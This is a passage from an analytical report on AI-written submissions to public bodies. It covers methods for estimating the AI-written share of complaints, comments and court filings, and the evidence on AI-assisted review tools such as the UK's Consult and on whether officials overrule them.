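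Broad requests and repeated rounds probably add the most work for reviewers, and a larger number of short, clear requests the least. The annual statistics can't confirm this because they count requests, not staff hours. An official can skim five pages of misplaced legal argument in minutes, but a request for every email on a subject over several years may take days of searching, unless the authority can refuse it on cost. Each further round can bring in a second official, who has to reconstruct what the first one did.

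### Why the cause is hard to establish

Freelancer.com gave its writing tool only to some members, so researchers could compare them with the rest. Public services have no such comparison group, because ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at the same time. Any increase in submissions caused by AI should also be gradual, because people took time to discover what chatbots could do and the chatbots kept improving. A slow rise after 2022 would be consistent with an effect of AI, but many other things could also cause one.

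Three kinds of evidence can strengthen the case that AI has raised the number of submissions: a break in a previously stable series, growth concentrated in formulaic tasks, and traces of AI in the documents. The complaints to the American consumer bureau include some evidence of each kind.

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau nearly doubled, from 1.66 million in 2023 to 3.19 million in 2024, according to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*. This was the first increase of that size, and it came more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Jim McCarthy, who designed the bureau's complaints database, gave the magazine other reasons for the increase, including scams on social media, news coverage of the bureau's lawsuits and rules, and political issues.

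The growth was also mostly in complaints about credit reports, which made up about 5.8 million of the 6.6 million complaints in 2025. Even if every complaint in 2024 had been about credit reports, they would still account for at least 2.6 million of the 3.4 million increase. Disputing an entry on a credit report is repetitive work that suits a chatbot, but a template can also do it. Credit reporting was already the bureau's largest category in 2021, and Schmitz and colleagues point out that claims companies in other fields sent in templated claims in bulk long before language models.

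As for AI in the text, Rosenbaum cites an American study that found signs of it in 18% of complaints to the bureau. This shows that people used AI, but some of them would have complained anyway. The number of complaints that exist only because of AI is

total complaints × AI share × fraction of AI users who would otherwise have stayed silent.

If the 18% applied to all of the bureau's complaints in 2024, and half of the people who sent AI-written complaints would not have complained without AI, then AI would account for about 287,000 complaints, or 19% of that year's increase. If none of them would have complained without it, AI would account for 37%. The AI-written share may have been higher by 2025, and detectors miss some AI text. Still, the bureau's receiving many more complaints, many of them AI-written, doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

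Elsewhere, specific events explain part of an increase that might look like the effect of AI. Particle.news' *AI Chatbots Fuel Record Data‑Privacy Complaints in German States* reports that data protection complaints in Hesse rose from about 3,840 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in 2025. Hesse's data protection commissioner recognised many as chatbot letters by their style. But more than 1,600 concerned Schufa, Germany's main credit-rating company, after notable court rulings. Those rulings could explain up to about three-quarters of the increase, in which case other complaints still rose by roughly 15%.

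Changes in online filing can also affect the count. Complaints to the Pensions Ombudsman, a British body in Rosenbaum's data, swung sharply in mid-2023 because its online form went out of service and a rush of complaints followed its return. Organised campaigns can add to the count without any AI. Guido Fawkes runs one itself, inviting readers to propose questions for targeted requests to departments. Economic distress can raise benefit claims, refusals and appeals together, even if writing has become no easier. For benefits, the number of appeals per refusal would be more informative than total appeals, because it would remove the effect of a rise in refusals.

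### Where the numbers did not rise

Services with flat or falling submission numbers get little attention, and Schmitz and colleagues did not design their search to find them. The 2,204 candidates they left out don't show how common such services are, because most were excluded for lacking a public attribution, regardless of how their volume had changed.

British information requests fell in early 2026, even though they are easy to make. AI could save little effort on them, because a good request can be a single sentence. A benefit appeal needs an argument about rules and evidence, and winning it brings in money. Schmitz and colleagues expect the near-term risk to be highest where a service is both worth money and hard to use, and the figures roughly fit this. Benefit appeals, housing complaints and credit disputes, which can bring income, compensation or a cleaner credit record, have grown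 far more than information requests. One exception is petitions to the German parliament, which Сизов lists among the surges although petitioners seldom receive any money.

Limits on filing also help explain the differences. Each person can file only one tax return a year, however easy returns become to complete, and US patent filings, which carry fees, have fallen. Publishing replies may also reduce the number of requests. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) says that requests made through WhatDoTheyKnow, its website for public information requests, reduce the need for duplicates because anyone can read the replies. This should work for facts that many people want, but a published reply can't replace an individual benefit appeal.

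## Estimating how much of what arrives was written by AI

To work out how many complaints exist only because of AI, researchers need to know the AI share, which is the fraction of submissions, or of their text, that AI wrote or substantially rewrote. They can't observe it directly because a chatbot's letter looks much like any other, so they estimate it by running each document through a detector, studying the vocabulary of a whole collection, or asking the people who sent the documents.

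### Classifying documents one at a time

A detector is software that scores a text for signs of AI authorship. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds. Open Pangram is a language model trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars needs no labelled examples and measures how predictable the text is to a pair of language models.

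The researcher picks a threshold score and counts the documents above it. Two error rates distort that count. Sensitivity is the fraction of AI-written documents that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of human-written documents that it flags by mistake. Together they give

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate,

which rearranges to

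true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, apply it to scientific papers. They measure false positives on papers from 2020 to 2022 and assume that the detector misses no AI text, so their estimates will be too low if it misses any.

If a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 20% of a collection, the true share of AI-written documents is (20 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 21.3%. Out of 1,000 documents, it flags 200, and about 192 of those flags (96%) are correct. If it flags only 2% of another collection, the true share is 1.1%. The detector's error rates are the same, but the second collection contains so little AI text that about half of the 20 flags per 1,000 documents fall on human-written ones.

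The estimate for the whole collection is reliable in both cases if the error rates are right. The false-positive rate matters most when AI text is rare. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the second collection might contain no AI text at all. Sensitivity matters more when AI text is common, and if it were 60% instead of 90%, the true share in the first collection would be 32%.

A review body can therefore estimate the AI-written share of a collection accurately and still have no safe basis for accusing an individual. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 1,000 of 100,000 human-written letters. Newer detectors make fewer mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial one, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. But a low average can hide a higher rate for some groups, and Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content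 at Scale*, note that many detectors are biased against people who write in less dominant varieties of a language. The rate may also be higher for letters written today than for old web pages, because people have now spent several years reading chatbot prose.

An accusation of AI use can also do harm before anyone knows whether it is true. In October 2026, days after giving its award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no conclusive finding when they wrote.

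### Measuring a whole collection by its words

Liang and colleagues avoid classifying documents at all. They studied peer reviews for AI conferences, and treated the collection as a mixture,

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P describes how people write reviews, Q describes how a language model writes them, and α is the fraction of the text that came from the model.

To estimate P, they took reviews from before ChatGPT and counted how often each adjective appeared in a sentence. For Q, they gave a language model the same papers and reviewing instructions and counted the adjectives in its reviews. They then looked for the α that made the new reviews' mix of adjectives most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation. They tested the method on artificial mixtures whose α they already knew.

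Suppose an adjective appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 21 of every 1,000 AI sentences, and 3 of every 1,000 sentences in the new collection. Then α is (3 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 10%. This is the same correction used for detectors, with the adjective as the detector. The adjective misses about 98% of AI sentences, but that doesn't matter much when there are hundreds of thousands of sentences to count and many adjectives to combine.

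The method put the share at 10.6% of sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, both large conferences. It found no significant sign of ChatGPT in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. In the ICLR reviews, "commendable" became about ten times as common as before, and "meticulous" about 35 times as common.

These are shares of text. If AI wrote 20% of the sentences in a collection, it may have written 20% of the documents in full or 20% of every document.

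A simpler approach needs no AI-written samples. *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) projects from earlier years how often each word should appear, then measures the excess. If a word should appear in 1% of documents but appears in 6%, and AI is the only reason for the increase, then AI was used on at least 5% of the documents. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses AI-assisted documents that don't contain the word. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) uses marker words in the full text of papers from all fields and concludes that AI probably helped with more than 10% of those published in 2024.

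### Asking the people who submit

Asking people directly could reveal things that no detector can, such as whether someone used AI to translate their own letter or to invent its contents. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* says people should declare when they have intentionally used AI. It says larger cases with several experts should have several declarations, because a single catch-all statement is unlikely to be enough.

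People may not answer honestly when asked whether they used AI. Gray finds that academic authors still conceal or play down their use of it, even though many journals ask and careers depend on trust. An objector who fears that officials will take an AI-assisted letter less seriously also has a reason to keep quiet. Counting declarations will therefore probably underestimate AI use. An anonymous survey that cannot affect the outcome of a case might get franker answers, though it would miss people who don't respond.

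### Complaints in American federal courts

The best measurements of AI-written submissions to any review body come from complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits, in the American federal courts. The number of cases filed by people without lawyers has risen sharply, and two research projects have looked for AI-written text in the complaints.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026, 1,600 in all, and ran them through Pangram's commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. After that, the flagged share rose every year:

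| Year | Complaints flagged, of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 21 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 | 18.0% |

The correction hardly changes the 2026 figure because there are so few false positives. Sample size matters more. The 95% confidence interval around 18% runs from about 13% to 24%, and the two flags in 2023 could easily have been one or four. The direction of the trend is much more certain than any single year's value.

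The complaints came from a public archive that collects court documents when users of a browser extension open them. Those users are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, so the archive contains too few complaints from self-represented people. Shah and Levy argue that if such people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher than 18%. That is likely, although journalists and researchers who look up filings because they suspect AI would bias the estimate upward.

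*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs without using a commercial detector. It measured three features that earlier research associates with AI prose: sentences of similar length, many AI marker words, and a varied vocabulary. It flagged complaints with high combined scores, then subtracted the share that the same test flagged before ChatGPT's release. The net rise was 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and 4.3 points among those on standard court forms. Forms leave less room for free prose, so the lower figure may reflect AI being harder to detect there as well as people using it less.

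It is tempting to read 18.0% and 13.9% as two estimates of one number, but they measure different things.

| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Who filed | Lawyers and self-represented people | Self-represented people only |
| Kind of case | Non-prisoner civil cases | Civil rights and "other statutory" cases |
| Period | Early 2026 | December 2022 to September 2025 |
| What counts | Any text the detector attributes to AI | A high combined score for three features of style |
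| Adjustment | None | Subtracts the pre-ChatGPT rate |

Shah and Levy's detector flagged 30 of 600 complaints (5%) from 2023 to 2025, a period close to Cohen-Sasson's. Cohen-Sasson found a net rise of 9.8 points for form and non-form complaints together. The gap could mean that self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, but it could also come from the difference in method.

To get the true share, the correction formula also divides the net rise by the difference between the test's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. Cohen-Sasson had no complaints known to be AI-written with which to measure sensitivity. If the test caught 60% of AI-written complaints and wrongly flagged 10% of the others (both figures are invented), a net rise of 13.9 points would mean a true share of about 28%.

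Cohen-Sasson calls the score a proxy for AI-like drafting and checks it in several ways. A looser threshold gives a net rise of 15.4 points and a stricter one 10.3. The flagged share also rose in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but this is weak evidence because almost anything that grew steadily from 2023 to 2025 would have done the same. The features' tendency to appear together is more persuasive. All three appeared strongly in 2.1% of complaints before ChatGPT, 1.3 times what would be expected if they were unrelated, and in 8.3% afterwards, 2.6 times the expected share. A general change in legal style could make each feature more common, but would be less likely to bring them together in the same complaints.

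### Why an old yardstick goes wrong

The finding of AI in 18% of complaints to the American consumer bureau comes from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which applied the mixture method to 687,241 complaints. The estimate was about 1.5% before ChatGPT's release, which must be error, and reached 15.3% by August 2023. A year later it had risen only to 17.7%. Either most of the people inclined to use AI were already doing so, or newer models had become harder to recognise. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right, and because the data stop in 2024, they cover only the early period of AI use.

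Later evidence from the web makes the second explanation more plausible. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", appeared about 26 times per 10,000 words in both early 2024 and early 2026. Meanwhile, the share of .com pages that Open Pangram flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, and em dashes became twice as common. Someone relying on that word list alone would have concluded that AI writing had levelled off.

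People pick up phrases from the chatbots they use and repeat them in their own writing, which raises the false-positive rate above what researchers measured on old documents. The increase is hard to check because researchers can no longer easily collect a large sample of recent writing that certainly involved no AI.

Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to allow for such errors. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl between January 2019 and August 2026. Almost every flag on a page from before 2022 had to be a mistake, so they used those pages to estimate the false-positive rate separately by language, page length and type of site. They estimated sensitivity from collections of known AI text. Their Bayesian model treated both error rates as uncertain, allowed each to shift once after 2021, and estimated the AI share from all the data. It put the share of pages with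 AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 at about 24%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. Growth had sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year.

The old pages also showed that a detector's error rate can be much higher on real text than in testing. The researchers had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. A vendor's advertised error rate could be just as inaccurate for a planning authority's letters. The authority would get a much better estimate by running the detector on letters in its own files from before 2022.

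The narrow interval makes the web estimate look more certain than it is. According to the fitted model, Binoculars flagged AI text and human text on actual web pages at nearly the same rate, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. After 2021, the data also can't separate a change in the detector's sensitivity from a change in the amount of AI text, so the model has to assume that any change in sensitivity was small.

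Bestvater and colleagues used the same archive and open detector as Visokay and colleagues, but flagged only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English-only pages a month later. Correcting for detector errors explains little of the gap, since a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5%, roughly what the two projects report, would raise the 10% to only about 13%. Most of the gap must come from other choices, such as the threshold, how each project extracted text, and the exclusion of pages under 500 characters from the larger estimate.

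The detectors also disagreed on some individual pages. In the methodology published with its study, Pew Research Center reports that Open Pangram and a commercial version agreed on 96% of pages. Both classified most pages as human-written, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

Review bodies can't estimate the share of AI-written submissions simply by applying a figure from the web. Submissions are always newly written, so recent pages are a closer comparison than the web as a whole. Open Pangram flagged 35% of the dated pages published since ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carried a date, and a company's marketing page has little in common with a benefit appeal.

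### Comments, patents and planning objections

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what share of all comments on American regulations AI writes, and agencies generally can't tell which ones it wrote. Existing figures each cover a single consultation, and they differ widely.

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used Pangram to test all 144 comments in two recent proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. Pangram classed 131 of them, or 91%, as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Most of the 144 comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. A filing from the satellite operator Embratel showed how professionals may use the technology. Its opening sections, on the company's own situation, looked human, while several of the more routine later sections scored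 above 50% for AI.

Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, reports a much higher share for a 2025 consultation on student aid. Originality.ai's detector flagged 215 of the 707 comments that had at least 100 words. Lambert works for Originality.ai, which sells the detector, and the analysis includes no test on older comments and no correction for error. The consultation received 1,124 comments in total, so if none of the shorter ones involved AI, the flagged share would fall from 30% to 19%. Even 19% is far above the share of fully AI-generated comments at the telecoms regulator. The difference could be due to who took part, which detector the researchers used, or both.

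Another way to find machine-written campaigns is to compare comments with one another, since form letters share most of their wording. According to *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on American rules, campaigns increasingly vary the text of each letter, and the standard software for matching near-duplicates fails when a language model rewrites them. *DOCKET* describes reliable detection of such rewrites as an open problem.

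For patents, there seems to be no published estimate for 2026. Liang and colleagues tried the mixture method on patent applications as well as consumer complaints, but patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. The few that had appeared by late 2024 showed a very moderate rise in AI text, too small to support a firm conclusion. Applications from the first half of 2025 should be public by now, so someone could repeat the analysis with much better data.

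No one has measured the share of planning objections written by AI either. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* says English councils report starting to receive more AI-generated letters, but it gives no count. A council could estimate the share fairly cheaply by testing a few hundred objections from before 2022 and a few hundred from this year for AI writing.

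### What the share leaves open

Even an exact figure for the share of submissions written by AI would not show how many submissions AI had added, because some people who use AI would have written in anyway. It also would not show how many people were involved. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a housing application in the English Midlands that drew more than 500 objection emails from one resident, all apparently written by AI. If 100 neighbours had each sent a letter they wrote themselves, AI would have written 83% of the objections on behalf of 1% of the objectors.

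A person can still be responsible for a text that AI wrote. Another objector in the same account accidentally sent the council a whole conversation with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot had turned the person's concerns into a letter and linked them to planning policy. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrote the Technology Policy Institute's post about the telecoms comments from a researcher's prompts and a colleague's data. A detector would probably flag the post, but two identifiable people would still be responsible for its numbers.

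Knowing whether AI wrote a document doesn't tell us whether the content is good. Chai, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications*, compared 80 human-written patents with 80 from two AI drafting tools. The human-written patents mostly had surface errors such as typos, while the AI-drafted ones had more structural faults, such as text that didn't match the drawings. These are average differences for two tools in 2025, so an examiner still has to check whether each application's text matches its drawings, whoever wrote it.

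## What counts as delegating review to AI

Using AI to help check a submission becomes delegation when the AI's output settles a matter in place of a person's judgement. This can happen even with software that only makes suggestions, if nobody checks the basis for them.

### Degrees of delegation by the reviewer

AI can take part in review in at least seven ways, listed here roughly from the most clerical to the most consequential.

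| What the AI does | What its output can settle |
|---|---|
| Deduplicates | Whether two letters make the same point |
| Groups by topic | Which heading an argument goes under, and whether it gets one |
| Searches | Which documents an official finds |
| Summarises | What an official knows about a document without opening it |
| Ranks | What an official reads first, and what nobody reaches |
| Drafts the response | Which points the body answers, and with what reasons |
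| Decides | The outcome |

The order is only a rough guide, because clerical steps can involve judgement too. Suppose a farmer signs a campaign's form letter and adds one sentence about a blocked culvert. If the software counts the letter as a copy and an official reads only the original, the official never learns about the culvert.

Grouping comments by topic also takes judgement. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four language models 1,260 public comments on an American proposal about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models correctly identified support or opposition in 91% to 96% of a sample that people had labelled. But when the models named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four settled on the same theme for only 1.4% of comments. When a convenience store worker wrote that minimum stock levels would make fresh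 food spoil, one model labelled the argument "small store burden" and another "inventory waste". Both are fair readings, but an official who saw only the labels would learn of a different problem from each.

Giving the models 17 categories written by nutrition experts raised full agreement to 30%, but individual models still matched the human label for only 41% to 70% of the sample. Newer models would probably do better, but someone would still have to choose when two readings are fair.

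Whether ranking comments with AI counts as delegating review depends on how far down the list staff get. If they eventually read all 45,000 comments, the ranking only sets the order. If they have time for only 2,000, the ranking determines which 43,000 go unread. The same software can therefore be a clerical aid in a well-staffed office but take over part of the review when staff are overloaded.

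### A test for the hard cases

Two officials may sign the same AI draft, one after reading the file and forming a view, the other after reading only the draft. The signatures look identical. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the person would have noticed, and changed the outcome, had the AI been wrong. To do so, the official has to see the material that reveals the error, recognise the error, and be free to act on it:

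share of errors corrected = P(sees) × P(recognises, having seen) × P(acts, having recognised).

If an official opens the original submission half the time, recognises 60% of the errors in those cases and fixes 90% of the errors they recognise, they will correct 27% of all errors, and the other 73% will go out under their name.

The first factor is usually the problem with ranking, because nobody sees the items at the bottom, while the second is more often the problem with signing. The third depends on management. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers in an office that measures throughput need to be able to override a system without harming their careers. It also recommends training them on cases known to be wrong. An office could use such cases to measure the second factor by mixing faulty drafts with real ones.

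The approval rate is a poor substitute for that measurement. If one office's tool is wrong 10% of the time and officials catch 90% of its errors, they change 9% of its drafts and approve the rest, and 1% of the final decisions are wrong. If another office's tool is wrong 30% of the time and officials catch 30% of its errors, they also change 9% of its drafts, but 21% of the final decisions are wrong.

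Under this test, much of the ordinary work of government would also count as delegated review. Ministers have always signed letters based on summaries by junior staff or consultants, but in those cases a person had judged the submission. The mistakes of a team of human readers are also scattered, whereas one AI system may misread the same point every time. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on labelling text, which found that errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's suggestions than when they worked alone.

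### Delegation by the submitter

Submitters can have AI polish a letter, draft it, choose whether to file it, or file it and answer the replies without anyone reading them. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar of a finished letter has delegated very little. When AI writes the draft, how much the person has delegated depends on how carefully they read it. A tenant who reads an AI draft and deletes a complaint about a repair the landlord did carry out has reviewed it as a careful official would.

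Omissions are harder to notice than errors. *DOCKET* reports that when models were asked how a proposed rule should change, they mostly made the same points as government and industry commenters. They rarely made those of labour unions, advocates or individuals, and telling the models to write as such a person didn't help. A warehouse worker might therefore sign a sensible comment on a safety rule without noticing that the comment leaves out what only a warehouse worker would know.

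An AI agent that watches planning notices and recommends which ones to oppose raises the same problem as ranking, because its user never hears about the others. Few people seem to delegate this much, judging by the surges Schmitz and colleagues collected. But even limited delegation may affect honesty. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites research showing that people who delegate an action to a machine can feel less responsible for it and behave more dishonestly. An applicant might leave an exaggeration in an AI draft that they would not have written themselves.

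Submitters are generally freer than officials to delegate. People have long had lawyers handle their cases, and only the review body has a duty to consider the submissions it receives.

### Thirty comments among 45,000

Suppose an agency receives 45,000 comments, and 30 of them each raise a different point that it must answer. An AI tool picks out the comments that staff should read. If the tool has a 95% chance of catching each of the 30, and its misses are independent, it has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of catching them all. If its chance of catching each one is 99%, its chance of catching them all rises to 74%. To have a 95% chance of catching all 30, it would need a 99.8% chance of catching each one.

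Staff could check a random sample of what the tool discards. Say it discards nearly all the comments, and staff read 3,000 of the discards and find nothing important. By a standard rule of thumb, at 95% confidence, the share of important comments in the pile could still be as high as 3 divided by the sample size. That is 1 in 1,000, or about 45 comments, which is more than the 30 there were to begin with. If the tool had missed ten of the 30, staff would still have had about a 50% chance of finding none of them. If it had missed only one, they would need to read 95% of the pile to have a 95% chance of finding it.

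A more efficient check is to plant comments that raise points known to matter. If the tool finds all of 300 planted comments, the same rule of thumb puts its miss rate below about 1%, provided they are as hard to spot as the real ones. It is also generous to assume that the tool misses comments independently of one another. When three people raise the same point, the agency needs to catch only one of their comments. This repetition helps if the tool misses comments by chance, but not if it can't recognize the point.

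Human readers also miss a lot. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers search thousands of abstracts for studies to include in a systematic review. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier finding that a single reader missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies (range 0 to 58%). The worst case was an inexperienced reader who missed 11 of 19, according to *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a trained online crowd found 109 of 123 eligible studies among 10,198 records.

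AI can do better than this. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that the AI system otto-SR caught 96.7% of relevant articles, while a conventional process with two human readers caught 81.7%. At those rates, the AI would have a 37% chance of catching all 30 comments, and the human readers would have a 0.2% chance.

Such comparisons need care. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) found in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* that individual readers erred on about 11% of abstracts, but that figure includes both irrelevant papers let through and relevant ones missed. It also excludes any study that both readers wrongly rejected, because the study then dropped out of the process. More importantly, medical reviewers work to written criteria, while officials may recognise an important point only when they read it. Fatigue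 probably makes officials less accurate than these figures suggest, but the comparisons don't isolate its effect.

### What the Consult evaluations measured

The most detailed public evidence on AI sorting in government concerns Consult, a tool the UK government's Incubator for AI built to analyse free-text answers to public consultations. The transparency record *Consult*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes how the tool gauges whether each answer agrees with the proposal, generates topics, merges similar ones and rewords them neutrally. Officials approve the list of topics before the tool assigns them to answers.

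Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested Consult on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger test on disability benefit reforms at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Both use the F1 score, which combines the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose with the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. A perfect score is 1. If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

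| | Scottish consultation | DWP consultation |
|---|---|---|
| People checking the themes | 6 | 125 |
| Answers left unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| Average F1 score | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| Themes added by reviewers | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Themes removed by reviewers | 763 | 6,498 |
| Median time per answer | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |

In the DWP test, pairs of reviewers gave identical themes to only 65% of answers, so reviewers agreed with Consult more often than with each other. This partly follows from the design, because reviewers started with Consult's themes already ticked and changed whatever they disagreed with. If two reviewers each leave 73% of answers alone, and their edits are independent, both will leave the same answer alone only 53% of the time. Unless they often make the same edits, they will agree with each other less than either agrees with the tool. A reviewer who approved everything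 would give Consult a perfect score. In a fairer comparison, people would choose themes before seeing the tool's suggestions.

The reviewers don't seem to have approved everything blindly. They changed more than a quarter of the answers in the DWP test, and the answers they reviewed in 20 to 30 seconds averaged 44 words, which is short enough to read in that time. But Consult's scores against reviewers could vary a great deal. On answers from one campaign, they were between about 0.42 and 0.46 in the first round and about 0.86 in the second.

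Consult was much weaker at recognising that an answer fitted none of its themes. In the Scottish test it used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. Some of those labels were mistakes or a place to put negative answers, and reviewers later found that most of the missing points had been on the tool's original list but were lost when the list was shortened. Other research finds a similar tendency to merge themes. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a language model produced fewer and much larger themes than human analysts. An analyst in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) complained that GPT-5 broadened themes until they were less useful, but was still comfortable using it for the remaining answers.

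In the DWP evaluation, reviewers' changes moved each theme by an average of only half a place in the rankings, but the evaluation left out themes that applied to fewer than 5% of answers. In the example of 45,000 comments, a theme found in 2,200 of them would fall below that threshold, and the 30 comments that the agency must answer make up 0.07%. The evaluations are therefore good evidence that Consult can show officials which concerns are common, but weak evidence that it can find a rare point with legal weight.

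The time savings are probably large but hard to measure. According to an estimate in the Civic Tech Field Guide, about 25 analysts need three months to process 30,000 responses by hand. That covers whole responses and the final report, while the 19 and 23 seconds are for checking one answer to one question. Scottish officials said Consult saved them a lot of time, but approving the themes was so demanding that Makinson and colleagues judged the process unsustainable for future consultations. The Incubator for AI says in *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* that early tests suggested the tool would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. It is still testing Consult on a small number of consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

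### Whether people overrule the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong, about 77% of those in which the number came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what to count. So the same person can have real control over typing errors but very little over errors of interpretation, which matter more in most legal and planning decisions.

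It isn't clear how much of this was deference to AI, because the experiment had no comparison group working without suggestions. In one case, the AI's suggestion was right but seemed wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules well, and only 21% of participants judged the case correctly. Most overruled the AI, which suggests confusion more than deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a cleaner measure, which is how often people abandon a correct judgement after wrong advice from AI.

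The experiment gives clearer evidence about effort. The half of participants who had to supply the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. Their overall accuracy was about the same, because they also overruled fewer correct suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught more errors. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. An office that lets staff accept a draft with one click but asks for a page of reasons to reject it should expect fewer rejections.

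Experts may be less prone to automation bias when doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks that matched their real jobs found much weaker bias or none. Deference can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

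When officials face a backlog, their expertise may do less to keep them checking the AI's work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental load is high. The evidence on time pressure alone is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*.

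### Recovering lost points, or emptying the review

The case for AI sorting is that human analysts can miss important points, because in large consultations they usually draw up their themes from a sample of responses. If they sampled 500 of the 45,000 comments, there would be a 72% chance that the sample contained none of the 30 important ones. They might still notice those points when reading the rest, but only if they had time to question the categories. Consult builds its themes from every available answer, and the Scottish officials said it left them more time to think about what the answers meant.

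Caputo (2026) is even more hopeful in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, arguing that agencies could use AI to process masses of comments, while courts, legislators and the public use it to test the agencies' reasoning. American regulators, for example, took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change one number in an air quality standard. As a safeguard, agencies would document each system's purpose, tests and versions, and courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems.

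On a gloomier reading, staff may check less as they come to trust the tool. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every answer, and later thought they should have trusted the AI's original themes more. They may have been right about the themes, but an official who checks only a sample can't correct errors in the other answers. After a year of good samples, the office may also have moved the staff who did the checking to other work. Officials would then still approve the themes and sign the report, but they would have little chance of noticing what the tool had left out.

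The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, compromised between the two. It received 50,114 responses, all but 1,769 of them through campaigns, and used Consult to help identify themes in open-text answers to its questionnaire. Policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and campaign groups sent in their own formats. This makes sense if long submissions contain more evidence. It also means that an organisation with the staff to write a long submission is sure of a human reader, but officials may see only a percentage that includes the questionnaire answers of a swimmer who fell ill.

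## Public comments on proposed regulations

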